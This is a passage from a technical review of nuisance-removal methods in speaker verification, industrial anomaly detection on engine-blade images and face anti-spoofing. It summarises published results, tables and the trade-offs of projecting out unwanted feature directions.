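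The same calculation with B finds directions along which the amount of variation between speakers differs across subsets. The developer then combines the directions from the averages, W and B into one nuisance subspace. Estimating W and B requires speaker labels, but without them the developer can use each subset's total covariance instead.

The table gives Aronowitz's results on the 2010 trials. The six-subset version ignores gender, and the two-subset version uses one landline release and one mobile release.

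| Differences removed | Subsets | Directions removed | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 8.20% |
| Averages | 12 | 10 | 3.75% |
| Within-speaker covariance | 12 | 100 | 3.37% |
| Between-speaker covariance | 12 | 100 | 3.53% |
| All three | 12 | 10 + 30 + 30 | 3.15% |
| All three | 6 | 5 + 30 + 30 | 3.00% |
| All three | 2 | 1 + 30 + 30 | 3.30% |
| Averages and total covariance, no speaker labels | 2 | 1 + 25 | 3.49% |
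| None, trained on Mixer | – | 0 | 2.41% |

Removing all three kinds of difference closed between 85% and 90% of the gap between the Switchboard and Mixer systems. With 12 subsets, the Switchboard system made about 360 fewer false rejections and 20,700 fewer false acceptances. A smaller share of the gap closed on the cost measure from NIST's 2010 evaluation, which penalises false acceptances heavily. The Switchboard system's cost fell from 0.687 to 0.463, compared with 0.374 for the Mixer system.

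The covariance matrices helped most when there were few subsets, because the averages of two subsets differ along only one direction, while their covariance matrices can differ along many. Removing only the direction between the two averages gave an error of 5.28%.

Aronowitz also compared the averages version with removing the directions of greatest total variation. On the domain robustness task, removing those directions gave 7.42%, compared with 3.75% for IDVC. So the benefit came from choosing directions along which the datasets differ, not just from removing the i-vector's most variable directions.

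### The cost of removing too much

The Switchboard subsets differed most along the direction corresponding to the speaker's gender. In a conference talk recorded by SuperLectures, Aronowitz said that removing this direction made the results slightly worse, and that the improvement came from removing the directions after it.

In *Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch*, Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022) deliberately removed gender by projecting out a gender direction before scoring NIST's 2021 evaluation. That evaluation contained no trials comparing a man with a woman, so gender could never help to reject an impostor. A bank will receive calls from impostors of both sexes, so the same projection could make its system worse at rejecting impostors whose sex differs from the customer's, an effect the evaluation did not measure.

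For the covariance matrices, Aronowitz got good results by removing 50 to 150 directions, though errors rose again beyond roughly 100. The system trained on Mixer had little mismatch to correct. Removing fewer than 50 directions did not change its performance significantly, and removing more made it clearly worse. Removing only the differences between averages raised its error slightly, from 2.41% to 2.45% or 2.60%, depending on which collections supplied the subsets.

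When the projection removed more than about 150 directions, the Switchboard and Mixer systems performed almost alike. Aronowitz interpreted this to mean that it had removed most or all of the mismatch, along with some useful information about the speakers. A developer who checks only that a detector performs equally well under old and new conditions could therefore remove far too many directions.

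The curves behind these numbers come from the 2010 trials, which a developer with no deployment data would not have. This matters less because a wide range of ranks is acceptable. The averages version largely avoids the problem, because removing every available direction worked best.

### Whitening and the change to new languages

Whitening subtracts a dataset's average and rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. Like within-class covariance normalization, it weakens noisy directions without deleting them. *Domain Mismatch Compensation for Speaker Recognition Using a Library of Whiteners* (2015) describes a library of whitening transforms trained only on data from outside the target setting. On the 2013 challenge, the library compared favorably with IDVC and with ordinary whitening based on target data.

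In NIST's 2016 evaluation, the training recordings were mostly in English, but the test recordings were in Tagalog, Cantonese, Cebuano or Mandarin. NIST also gave developers a small amount of unlabeled speech in those languages.

Shon and colleagues found that IDVC had almost no effect there. On the Cebuano and Mandarin trials, the error was 21.02% without it and 21.10% with it. Their own method, recursive whitening, whitens the i-vectors with the unlabeled target recordings, finds the training collection now closest to those recordings, and whitens again with that collection. This lowered the error to 17.48%, and adding IDVC lowered it to 17.01%. On the Tagalog and Cantonese trials, recursive whitening reduced the error only from 14.10% to 13.66%.

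In contrast, Lee, Sun and colleagues, a large consortium that included Aronowitz, called IDVC "extremely effective" on the same evaluation in *The I4U Submission to the 2016 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. Two of the consortium's teams described which subsets they used. One removed 16 directions and the other three, but both included unlabeled recordings in the new languages. Those recordings may explain part of the disagreement, since differences among English collections probably reveal little about a change of language. Shon and colleagues had also whitened with target recordings before applying IDVC, and the whitening would already have corrected much of the offset.

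### From i-vectors to neural networks

By then, neural networks were replacing i-vectors. An x-vector is a feature vector from a network trained to tell many speakers apart, usually on recordings with artificial noise and echo added. *Semi-Supervised Nuisance-Attribute Networks for Domain Adaptation* (Lin, Mak and colleagues, 2019) tested IDVC on both kinds of vector. The test used the 2016 evaluation and included its development recordings among the subsets, so IDVC had access to target data.

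| Method | i-vectors | x-vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.78% | 10.74% |
| IDVC, 6 directions | 12.17% | 11.24% |
| Nuisance-attribute network | 11.95% | 10.35% |

IDVC improved the i-vectors but made the x-vectors worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that x-vectors are more robust to mismatch, so adaptation has less to correct. Aronowitz's results with Mixer fit this explanation, since the projection also slightly hurt performance there when there was little mismatch to remove. But the difference for x-vectors is half a percentage point on one evaluation, and their minimum detection cost stayed at 0.65.

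The nuisance-attribute network replaces the projection with a learned correction,

x' = x − g(f(x))

where f compresses the vector and g expands it again to estimate the nuisance part. Training minimises the differences between datasets after the correction. Lin and colleagues measured these with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions through the averages of chosen functions of the data. With their choice of functions, it penalises differences in both the averages and the second moments, so one measure covers much of what the two versions of IDVC treat separately. Another term keeps x' close to x. Without it, the network could make all datasets identical by mapping every recording to zero.

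The design allows f and g to be nonlinear, which would let the correction depend on where x lies, but the experiment used networks with a single linear hidden layer of 20 units. The gain over IDVC probably comes more from the training objective than from nonlinearity. Adding speaker labels from the training collections lowered the x-vector error only to 10.28% at best.

Aronowitz also looked for an alternative to deleting directions. In the talk, Aronowitz described adding a separate dataset term to the PLDA model, which had improved on the baseline but performed worse than the projection. Aronowitz (2017) returned to this approach in *Inter dataset variability modeling for speaker recognition*, modelling the variability between datasets instead of removing it.

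### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The usual defence against mismatch is now to train the network on very varied speech. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) describes the standard training data as large collections of recordings with added noise, simulated room echo and randomly masked parts of the spectrum. Other methods change the network itself. In *Bayesian Learning for Domain-Invariant Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing*, Li, Mak and colleagues (2025) normalise the network's internal features frequency by frequency, using learned weights that allow for uncertainty about the shift.

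Some systems still correct for dataset differences after the network has produced its speaker vectors. The open-source toolkit *Kiwano* (2026) includes CORAL, which adjusts the covariance of the training vectors to match unlabeled target data. Many systems also use adaptive score normalization, which rescales each score according to how closely the two recordings resemble a set of other speakers. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) cautions that this normalization does not guarantee well-calibrated scores, so a separate calibration step follows it.

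These measures reduce the problem without eliminating it. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of whether voices can serve as unique identifiers, concludes that changes in microphone, channel, language or recording procedure can still shift neural feature vectors and their scores.

Explicit projection is still used mainly for well-defined nuisances. For example, systems that identify the language of a recording sometimes mistake accented English for the speaker's native language. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) describes a correction that projects out a single direction and needs neither accented recordings nor retraining. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes researchers using the same operation to remove demographic information, but warns that a linear projection removes only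 what the features encode linearly.

The clearest recent test in speaker verification is *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026), where the task was to recognise people who switch languages between enrolment and test. The paper applied nuisance attribute projection to language instead of the telephone channel. It estimated the directions to remove using the differences between each speaker's average vectors in two languages, then removed 30 directions from neural feature vectors of 256 numbers.

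The projection lowered the equal error rate on the development trials from 2.70% to 2.18%, and removing 50 directions was slightly worse than removing 30. Training the network to hide the language from a second classifier gave an equal error rate of 4.39%. But the projection also raised the minimum detection cost, which gives more weight to false acceptances, from 0.64 to 0.73.

The development recordings also supplied the directions and the choice of rank, so the development trials favour the method. The evaluation used different speakers and 38 languages absent from training and development. Removing the language directions still reduced the error there, but only from 8.92% to 8.40%, a relative reduction of 6%, compared with 19% on the development trials.

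## Estimating nuisance by altering normal images in industrial inspection

The methods from speaker recognition need recordings made under different conditions, either several calls from each person or several datasets. A factory that has always used the same lamps has no equivalent set of images, but its engineers can brighten, darken or tint a photograph with software to get two pictures of the same object under different conditions.

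Cao and colleagues built their inspection method, Nuisance-Filtered Anomaly Detection (NFAD), on this idea. It compares each normal photograph with altered copies of itself and treats the differences between their feature vectors as nuisance variation. Because every pin stays in place in an altered copy, this avoids the problem of pins moving between repeated photographs of a tray. The drawback is that these differences cover only the conditions that someone thought to simulate, and only as well as the software imitates them.

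### Engine blades under changed conditions

The main test of NFAD uses AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft engine blade photographs that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*. Inspectors examine such blades by inserting an instrument through a borehole in the engine, so the lighting and viewing angle depend on where the hole is. AeBAD-S imitates this variation with real blades and full-size replicas.

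The training set has 521 photographs, all of blades without defects. The 1,639 test photographs fall into four groups. One group was taken under the same conditions as the training set, and the other three each change one thing, which is the background, the lighting or the camera position (the new positions mirror the original ones). The defects are damage from foreign objects such as sand or birds ("breakdown"), burns from hot gas ("ablation"), missing pieces ("fracture") and small grooves at the edge.

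Zhang and colleagues found that detectors that compare features with those of normal images, such as PatchCore, gave high anomaly scores to undamaged parts of a blade when conditions changed. These detectors scored each image by its highest-scoring region, so one such part was enough to cause a false alarm. Detectors trained on artificial defects tended to miss small defects instead.

### The teacher, the student and the residual

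NFAD uses two neural networks. The first, called the teacher, is DINOv3, a vision network pretrained on many general images. It divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and represents each patch by a feature vector of 768 numbers. NFAD takes these vectors from four of the teacher's layers and does not train the teacher further.

The second network, the student, learns to predict the teacher's vectors from photographs of sound blades only. During training, it receives each picture with 40% of the patches hidden, so it has to infer them from their surroundings. The residual of a patch is

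r = t − s

where t is the teacher's vector and s is the student's prediction. Both have length one, so the squared length of r is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The residual is small for the kinds of blade surface in the training set and larger for a crack. It also grows when the lamp changes, because the student learned only from pictures taken under the old one.

### Estimating directions from altered copies

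Seven of the twelve alterations imitate changes in lighting or camera. They multiply the brightness by 1.4 or 0.65, raise the contrast, change the mid-tones (a gamma adjustment), make the colours warmer, or apply shading that runs across or down the picture. The other five replace the background with black, grey, blue, near-white or random noise. The software treats a patch as background if its vector is unlike the teacher's summary vector for the whole picture.

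The estimation has four steps:

1. Pass the original picture and an altered copy through the teacher, and subtract the two vectors at each patch, Δ = t(copy) − t(original).
2. Average the matrix ΔΔᵀ over pictures, alterations and patches, separately for each family.
3. Keep the 16 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues from each family.
4. Turn these 32 vectors into an orthonormal basis, V.

This gives a separate V for each of the four layers. It requires no pictures of defects and none from the new conditions.

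The procedure closely resembles nuisance attribute projection, but it uses an altered copy of the image where that method uses a second call from the same speaker. Unlike that method, NFAD does not subtract the average displacement. Suppose two alterations move a patch by (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). Subtracting their average leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), so the estimated nuisance direction would be the second axis. NFAD keeps the average and correctly finds that nearly all the movement is along the first axis.

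### Scoring a picture and locating the defect

To score a whole image, NFAD removes all 32 directions from both the teacher's and the student's vectors. It then computes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two remainders, adds up the results for the four layers, and smooths the sum into a map. The image's score is the average of the highest-scoring 1% of the map's pixels.

Removing V from both vectors also removes it from the residual, leaving r'. If both remaining vectors have length L, one minus their cosine equals the squared length of r' divided by 2L². The score therefore depends on the size of the remaining residual relative to the remaining features, and the projection changes both.

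For locating a defect, full removal could erase its trace from the map. NFAD therefore removes less, on the assumption that a new lamp affects the whole picture while a defect affects a small part of it. It leaves in the quarter of the directions along which normal features vary mostly from place to place within a picture. It then removes only a fraction γ of the component along the other directions:

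γ = min(1, φ/τ), φ = (Σ eₚ)² / (P Σ eₚ²)

where eₚ is the discrepancy between teacher and student at patch p, P is the number of patches, and τ is the median value of φ in the training pictures. For example, in a picture of four patches, discrepancies of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give φ = 1, while discrepancies of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give φ = 0.25. If τ is 0.5, NFAD removes the whole component in the first picture but only half of it in the second.

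### Results on the engine blades

NFAD reached an AUROC of 91.0% on AeBAD-S, compared with 84.6% for the best rival, a detector that Zhang and colleagues published with the dataset. PatchCore scored 68.5%. NFAD's 91.0% was the best of five training runs, which averaged 90.8%. Results differ more between laboratories than between these runs. For example, *SPARC* reports only 64.1% for PatchCore on the same dataset.

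The headline figure averages four AUROCs, one for each condition, so it does not measure how well a single threshold would work across all four. The last two columns of the table, calculated from figures that Cao and colleagues report, give some indication of this. They compare the typical length of the residual on normal patches with its length under unchanged conditions, before and after the projection.

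| Condition | Sound / defective pictures | AUROC | Relative residual before | Relative residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 230 / 459 | 90.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New background | 93 / 212 | 95.6% | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| New lighting | 75 / 198 | 91.7% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| New viewpoint | 92 / 280 | 86.0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |

New backgrounds made the residuals of normal images 23% longer, and the projection reduced this excess to 10%. For new lighting, the excess fell only from 20% to 16%, although seven of the twelve alterations simulate lighting or camera changes. Replacing a background in software is probably more realistic than simulating a new lamp by multiplying the brightness.

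The excess did not change for new viewpoints, which makes sense because none of the alterations moves the camera. Viewpoint also has the lowest AUROC. However, the four groups contain different photographs, and some may be harder than others. The unchanged condition has a lower AUROC than two of the changed ones, so the differences between rows do not cleanly measure the effect of each change.

### How much the altered copies contribute

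The rest of the detector accounts for much of its lead. Without any projection, the teacher and student already reached 86.7%, which is better than the best rival. Cao and colleagues then tried several ways of choosing the directions:

| Directions removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Largest variation within ordinary pictures | 90.5% |
| Largest movement under alteration (NFAD) | 91.0% |
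| Largest movement relative to normal variation | 89.2% |
| Largest variation, filtered by the ratio of nuisance to normal variation | 87.4% |

Of the 6.4-percentage-point lead over the best rival, 2.1 points come from the base detector, 3.8 from removing directions of large ordinary variation, and 0.5 from using the altered copies to choose those directions. The 0.5-point gain is about as large as the range between the five training runs. The altered copies added 0.4 points on VisA and nothing on MVTec AD, two standard inspection datasets.

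The result for ordinary variation is surprising. These directions describe how patches of the same picture differ, such as the edge of a blade from its surface, and can be found without altered copies. In speaker recognition, by contrast, Aronowitz found that removing the directions of greatest total variation helped much less than removing those along which datasets differ.

The two methods in the last rows of the table did worse, even though they favour directions that vary strongly under alterations but little otherwise, which seems like a better definition of nuisance. Much of the benefit may come from deleting strongly varying directions, whatever makes them vary.

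The number of directions matters less. With 8, 16, 32 and 64 directions per family, the AUROC was 89.8%, 91.0%, 91.4% and 91.2%. The AUPRO, which measures how completely the map covers each defective area at low false alarm rates, was 91.1%, 90.8%, 90.0% and 90.3%. Removing more directions slightly improved detection but slightly worsened localization. A factory would not have the test pictures with known defects needed to make this comparison, but a poor choice within this range would lower either score by less than two points.

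Partial removal also had a small effect. Full projection raised AUPRO from 89.4% to 90.6%. Switching to partial removal left AUPRO unchanged but raised pixel-level AUROC from 94.4% to 94.9%.

### Why removal helps although defects overlap with the nuisance

Cao and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for defects lies inside the nuisance subspace. For each patch they computed

f = ‖V Vᵀ r‖² / ‖r‖²

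which is the share of the residual's squared length, or energy, that the projection removes. For 32 random directions out of 768, the expected share is 4.2%. On AeBAD-S it was 42.0% for defective patches and 42.1% for normal ones.

The shares might be equal only because both kinds of patch are subject to the same nuisance. To test this, Cao and colleagues subtracted the average residual of normal patches from that of defective patches, which cancels whatever the two have in common. The difference is the direction that best separates the two averages, and 58.1% of its energy was inside V. The figure was 64.2% on MVTec AD and 48.5% on VisA.

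Random directions are a weak baseline because residuals probably do not spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. It would be useful to know the overlap for directions of large ordinary variation, which worked almost as well. Still, the measurement shows that the directions obtained from altered copies are not free of defect evidence.

According to Cao and colleagues, the projection improves detection because some pictures have large residuals everywhere, caused by their lighting or background, and it lowers the scores of these pictures more than those of others. They say a defect still stands out from the rest of its own picture about as clearly as before, because the projection shortens defective and normal residuals by similar proportions. Under unchanged conditions, for example, residuals were 2.11 times as long on defective patches as on normal ones before the projection and 2.01 times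 afterwards.

Suppose a defect-free blade in unusual light has a residual energy of 12, of which 10 lies in V, and a defective blade in ordinary light has a residual energy of 9, of which 4 lies in V. Before the projection, the defect-free blade looks more abnormal. Removing the part in V leaves energies of 2 and 5, so the defective blade now looks more abnormal, even though it lost almost half its energy.

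The measured changes in ranking are consistent with this. Picture scores before and after projection had a rank correlation of 0.92, so the projection mostly preserved their order. But the AUROC was calculated separately for each condition, so a shift that raised every score in a condition equally would not change it. The explanation therefore holds only if the nuisance varies among pictures in the same condition. This is plausible, since the blades are not aligned and even the training pictures have three background colours. A test that mixed all the conditions would show the benefit of removing larger shifts more directly.

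### Other corruptions, networks and detectors

Cao and colleagues also altered the VisA test pictures at three levels of severity. These are the results at the highest:

| Change to the test pictures | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Contrast | 71.0% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Random noise | 80.6% | 85.1% |

None of the alterations used for estimation added blur or sensor noise, so the directions have some use beyond the changes they were based on. But the projection repaired only a small part of the damage. On unaltered pictures, both versions scored 98.8% in this test. (The comparison of components gives 98.2% for the unprojected detector on the same collection, so some of the settings may have differed.)

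On AeBAD-S, the projection raised the AUROC for all eight teacher networks that Cao and colleagues tried, by ten points on average. Most of the gain came from teachers that did badly without it. The AUROC rose from 63.0% to 83.1% with DINOv2, but by only 4.3 points with DINOv3 and 0.3 with the original DINO. Cao and colleagues attribute DINO's small gain to a performance limit it had already reached, but DINO started at 80.0%, and another teacher improved from 85.1% to 91.2%.

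Adding the projection to five existing detectors had a smaller effect. Four gained between 1.2 and 1.8 points, each at its best rank. The fifth, UniAD, gained half a point when the projection removed eight directions per family and lost four points when it removed 64. UniAD trains one model for many products, whereas NFAD estimates the directions for one product at a time. The detectors PatchCore and GLASS also got worse when the projection removed too many directions, so adding it to a detector without testing is not safe.

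A system can also handle new backgrounds before the image reaches the detector. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of MVTec AD with random textures, which lowered the performance of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 points. Its method finds the region containing the object, then inspects only that region.

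### Learning to ignore conditions during training

Altered copies can also serve as training data. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* introduced the ADShift benchmarks for this problem and a method called generalized normality learning (GNL). GNL modifies RD4AD, an earlier detector in which a student network reconstructs a teacher network's features from a compressed version of them. It makes two altered copies of each normal image and penalises differences between the copies' features and the original's, both in the compressed version and at the end of the reconstruction. GNL doesn't use shifts or shears, because they could turn a normal object into a defective one.

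GNL also adjusts each test image. It sorts the feature values of the test image and of a randomly chosen normal training image, then moves each test value halfway towards the training value of the same rank. This brings the overall distribution of feature values closer to that in training and largely preserves the pattern within the image.

One benchmark treats photographs of one class, such as houses, as normal and tests the detector on paintings, cartoons and sketches. RD4AD had an average AUROC of 58.8% on these unfamiliar styles. The training penalty alone raised it to 61.7%, the adjustment at test time alone to 61.1%, and the two together to 65.3%. GNL raised the AUROC from 90.1% to 94.1% on MVTec AD pictures with added noise, but lowered it from 98.6% to 98.0% on unaltered pictures.

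Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Filter or Compensate* that GNL trains the student to ignore conditions, but the teacher's features still contain them, so a new lamp can still cause a mismatch between the two. Their method, FiCo, adds small networks that restore information about the conditions to the student's output. Other parts of the training keep the student's underlying features free of both condition effects and anomalies. FiCo scored 1.2 points higher than their own run of GNL on MVTec, averaged over original and altered conditions, and 2.9 points higher on the benchmark with different artistic styles.

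On AeBAD-S, however, FiCo scored 75.7% in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, below the 81.1% of RD4AD, on which it builds. Doing well on digitally altered pictures evidently doesn't guarantee doing well when the real background, lamp or camera changes. NFAD also relies on digital alterations, but it can change its directions without retraining the networks.

In masked multi-scale reconstruction, the best competing method on AeBAD-S, Zhang and colleagues hide parts of each normal picture and train a network to reconstruct the features of the whole picture at several scales. They do not train on altered lighting. The network has to learn how the parts of a blade relate to each other, and these relations should change less than brightness or colour when the conditions change. NFAD's student also trains with hidden patches, which may be one reason it performed well even without the projection.

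*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) takes a more theoretical approach. It derives a necessary condition for features to be invariant under distribution shift and adds a training penalty that encourages features to meet that condition.

### Using labels for the nuisance

When photographs from several conditions are available, engineers can label each one with its condition. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) uses such labels. It gives the example of a traffic violation detector whose training videos happen to show only male bus drivers. The detector may flag a woman who is driving a bus legally. Developers can't list all possible violations in advance, but they can specify that the driver's gender is irrelevant.

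Red PANDA trains its feature network to spread out the pictures within each labeled group, such as all photographs from one camera angle, without contrasting pictures from different groups. Each group should then fill the feature space in a similar way, so the features no longer reveal the group. A second network is trained to reconstruct each picture from its features and label, which helps keep useful information in the features. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest normal training picture.

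This approach resembles the removal of dataset differences in speaker recognition, but it tries to match the groups' whole distributions instead of removing directions along which their averages or covariances differ. It has a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues note that the relevant features should have similar distributions in all the groups. If one camera photographs mostly one product, making the groups look alike may also hide differences between products.

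Their tests separate false alarms from missed anomalies. In each collection, they withheld some combinations of object and condition from training, such as one car model seen from one angle. Pictures of these combinations are normal but unfamiliar, so a detector should score them like other normal pictures, which would give an AUROC of 50% between the two groups. It should score real anomalies higher.

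On SmallNORB, a collection of toy objects seen from different angles, scoring pictures by the distance between ordinary pretrained features usually ranked unfamiliar normal pictures as more abnormal than familiar ones (AUROC 81.9%). Red PANDA lowered this AUROC to 58.1% and raised the AUROC for real anomalies against unfamiliar normal pictures from 76.8% to 94.3%.

Red PANDA's results were weaker on a dataset that mixed photographs and line drawings of shoes. It detected real anomalies much better than the pretrained features did, with an AUROC of 78.1% versus 50.0%, but it was more likely to give high scores to unfamiliar normal pictures (71.1% versus 63.1%). Cohen and colleagues warn that such methods work less well on ordinary, uncurated photographs.

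### Using pictures from the new conditions

A factory that has just changed its lamps can photograph a few defect-free products under the new lighting. *SPARC* uses up to eight such images to estimate a separate nuisance subspace at each image position. It subtracts the average of the feature vectors at that position, finds all the directions in which they vary (at most seven), and removes those directions from the features of new images and from the stored normal features.

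Using one subspace for the whole picture, as NFAD does, produced almost no improvement. With a separate subspace for each position, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, the collection with varied lighting, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. The smaller gain may be because *SPARC* requires the same position to show the same part of the object in every picture, and the engine blades in AeBAD-S are not aligned. But another detector, SubspaceAD, improved from 73.6% to 88.1% on the same blades, so alignment cannot be the only factor.

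Some of the gain on MVTec AD 2 may arise because calibration and test images can show the same scene under different lighting. When *SPARC* kept calibration and test scenes separate, its detection gains were smaller but still positive for most detectors.

A change of lighting can affect detection and localization differently. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared two versions of one detector on the same collection, under regular light and a first altered lighting condition. Under the altered light, one version lost 5.1 points of detection AUROC and 4.3 points of localization AUPRO, while the other lost 1.7 points of AUROC and 9.3 points of AUPRO. These figures are imprecise because each comparison included only 4 to 12 normal images per product and condition.

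In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tried to do without calibration images. The method subtracts the nearest normal feature vector from that of each patch in a test image and arranges the residuals in a matrix. It then splits the matrix into a part that follows a few shared directions and a part that is large in only a few patches, and scores the image by the second. The idea is that a new lamp affects many patches in a similar way, whereas a defect affects only a few.

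On AeBAD-S, with all conditions mixed, this raised the AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%. The AUROC rose by 10 to 13 points for ablation, fracture and grooves, but fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for breakdown. On four MVTec AD products under unchanged conditions, the average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.3%. Muhamath concluded that real defects can also follow a few shared directions, and that a local reflection can look as concentrated as a defect.

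## Separating spoof evidence from identity, camera and lighting in face anti-spoofing

Face anti-spoofing means deciding whether the face in front of a camera is live or a copy. Someone trying to get into another person's banking app might hold up a printed photograph, play a video on a tablet or wear a mask. Engineers call these presentation attacks, or spoofs. Unlike factory defects, spoofs come from people who want them to look normal.

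Face recognition cannot detect spoofs by itself. Its developers make it robust to changes in pose, lighting and blur, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers exploit this robustness. An anti-spoofing detector has to look for small details, such as the texture of paper, a lack of depth, or moiré patterns (the wavy bands that appear when a camera films a screen).

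The nuisances are the person's identity, the camera, the lighting and, in research, the dataset. *Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing via Content-aware Composite Prompt Engineering* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main difficulty as interference between these nuisances and the subtle clues to a spoof. Nuisances and spoofs can also change the same properties of a picture. For example, cheap cameras and printers both shift colours.

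Feng and colleagues' training procedure shows that developers have to decide for themselves which image changes count as evidence of a spoof. The procedure alters some of the training pictures at random. A picture keeps its label if the alteration imitates a shaking hand or a low-resolution camera, but its label changes to "spoof" if the alteration imitates the colour distortion of a print or the moiré of a display. NFAD, the inspection method described above, treats warmer colours as nuisance. Treating them that way in a face detector could remove evidence of a print.

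### Measuring errors on an unfamiliar dataset

Most studies use four public video datasets: OULU-NPU (O), CASIA-FASD (C), Idiap Replay-Attack (I) and MSU-MFSD (M). They are fairly small. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) lists 4,950 videos of 55 people for OULU-NPU, filmed with six cameras in three sessions, and 440 videos of 55 people for MSU-MFSD, filmed with two cameras. The survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes serious differences between the four datasets in resolution, lighting and sensor noise.

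In the leave-one-dataset-out protocol, researchers train a detector on three of the collections and test it on the fourth. They repeat this until each collection has been the test set, and usually average the four results.

The usual measure is the half total error rate (HTER), which averages the share of live faces rejected and the share of spoofs accepted. If a detector rejects 6 of 100 live faces and accepts 20 of 200 spoofs, its HTER is (6% + 10%) / 2 = 8%. The two rates count equally, however many live faces and spoofs there are.

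The HTER depends on the threshold, and studies choose it differently. Feng and colleagues set it at the point on the test set where the two error rates are equal, which makes the HTER the same as the equal error rate. A bank launching an app in a new country has no labeled spoofs from there, so it has to fix the threshold beforehand, and its errors will probably be higher than on the benchmark.

### Nuisance attribute projection on faces

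Researchers have hardly tried explicit projection on this problem. The clearest example is *Face Presentation Attack Detection using Nuisance Attribute Projection* (Cubelos Ordás, 2018), a student paper from the University of Ljubljana. It applies nuisance attribute projection, a method from speaker recognition, to greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, treating each as a vector of 10,000 numbers. Earlier work had used the method to remove lighting effects in face recognition.

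In speaker recognition, the directions to remove come from differences between recordings of one person. Cubelos Ordás subtracted each person's average live picture from that person's spoof pictures and kept the 50 directions in which the differences were largest. These differences contain whatever separates a spoof from the live person, including reflections and shadows, so the subspace holds evidence of spoofing as well as nuisance. Projecting it out would damage the detector. Cubelos Ordás instead kept the part of each picture that lies inside the subspace, and classifiers used either that part or a description of its edges.

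The best true positive rates were 88.3% on OULU-NPU, using recordings from only one of its phones, and 69.5% on CASIA-FASD. These rates do not account for false alarms. Cubelos Ordás trained and tested a separate system on each dataset, so there is no cross-dataset result.

The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether removing camera or lighting directions helps. One could test this directly by estimating directions from the differences between live recordings of the same people on different phones, such as those in OULU-NPU, then removing those directions and testing on another dataset.

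*SNAP* (2026) tries something closer to this on voices. To detect synthetic speech, it averages each speaker's feature vectors, finds the main directions along which those averages differ, and projects those directions out of the features. The directions would be useful for recognizing speakers, but they are a nuisance here because the differences between speakers can be much larger than the traces of speech synthesis.

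### Training separate encoders for liveness, content and dataset

Most work on faces trains a network to separate out nuisance variation instead of estimating its directions in a fixed feature space. *Learning Facial Liveness Representation for Domain Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Chen, Tsao and colleagues, 2022) uses three encoders, networks that each turn the picture into a feature vector.

The content encoder represents the shape and position of the face, which a photograph shares with its subject. A decoder has to use the encoder's vector to reproduce the output of PRNet, an existing network that maps the contours and landmarks of a face.

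A domain is a source of data, and here each training dataset is one. The domain encoder represents lighting, image quality and other properties of the collection, and a domain classifier has to predict the dataset from this encoder's vector.

The liveness encoder feeds a classifier that separates live faces from spoofs with a margin between them. The deployed system uses only this encoder and its classifier.

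The liveness encoder could still record which dataset an image came from, so Chen and colleagues added a confusion loss. This loss is the squared distance between the domain classifier's output for a liveness vector and an equal probability of 1/S for each of the S training datasets. With three datasets, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.33, and equal probabilities give a penalty of zero. Similar penalties discourage liveness information in the content and domain vectors, and dataset information in the content vector.

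In the leave-one-dataset-out test, the method had an average HTER of 11.3%, the same as SSDG, a leading method from 2020. It did somewhat better than SSDG on a harder test. Chen and colleagues trained on three of the four usual collections, whose spoofs are prints and replayed videos, and tested on CelebA-Spoof, a large collection that also contains 3D masks. The table gives averages over the four possible training sets.

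| Version | HTER on CelebA-Spoof |
|---|---|
| Liveness encoder only | 37.8% |
| With content encoder | 35.6% |
| With domain encoder | 28.6% |
| With both | 19.6% |
| SSDG | 21.4% |

Separating the dataset helped much more than separating facial content, and doing both helped more than the sum of their individual gains. But an HTER of 19.6% is still high. The test changed the dataset and the attack types at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the masks.

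### Treating each person as a domain

Comparing datasets can miss differences between videos in the same collection, such as lighting, resolution and the person shown, and a developer with only one dataset can't make the comparison at all. Aronowitz faced a similar limit in speaker recognition, where the averages of two subsets differ along only one direction.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Face Anti-spoofing via Finer Domain Partition and Disentangling Liveness-irrelevant Factors*, treated each person as a domain. They trained one network, U, to detect spoofs and another, V, to recognise people, and pushed their features towards right angles. For a batch of B pictures, with every vector scaled to length one, the orthogonality loss is

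(1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

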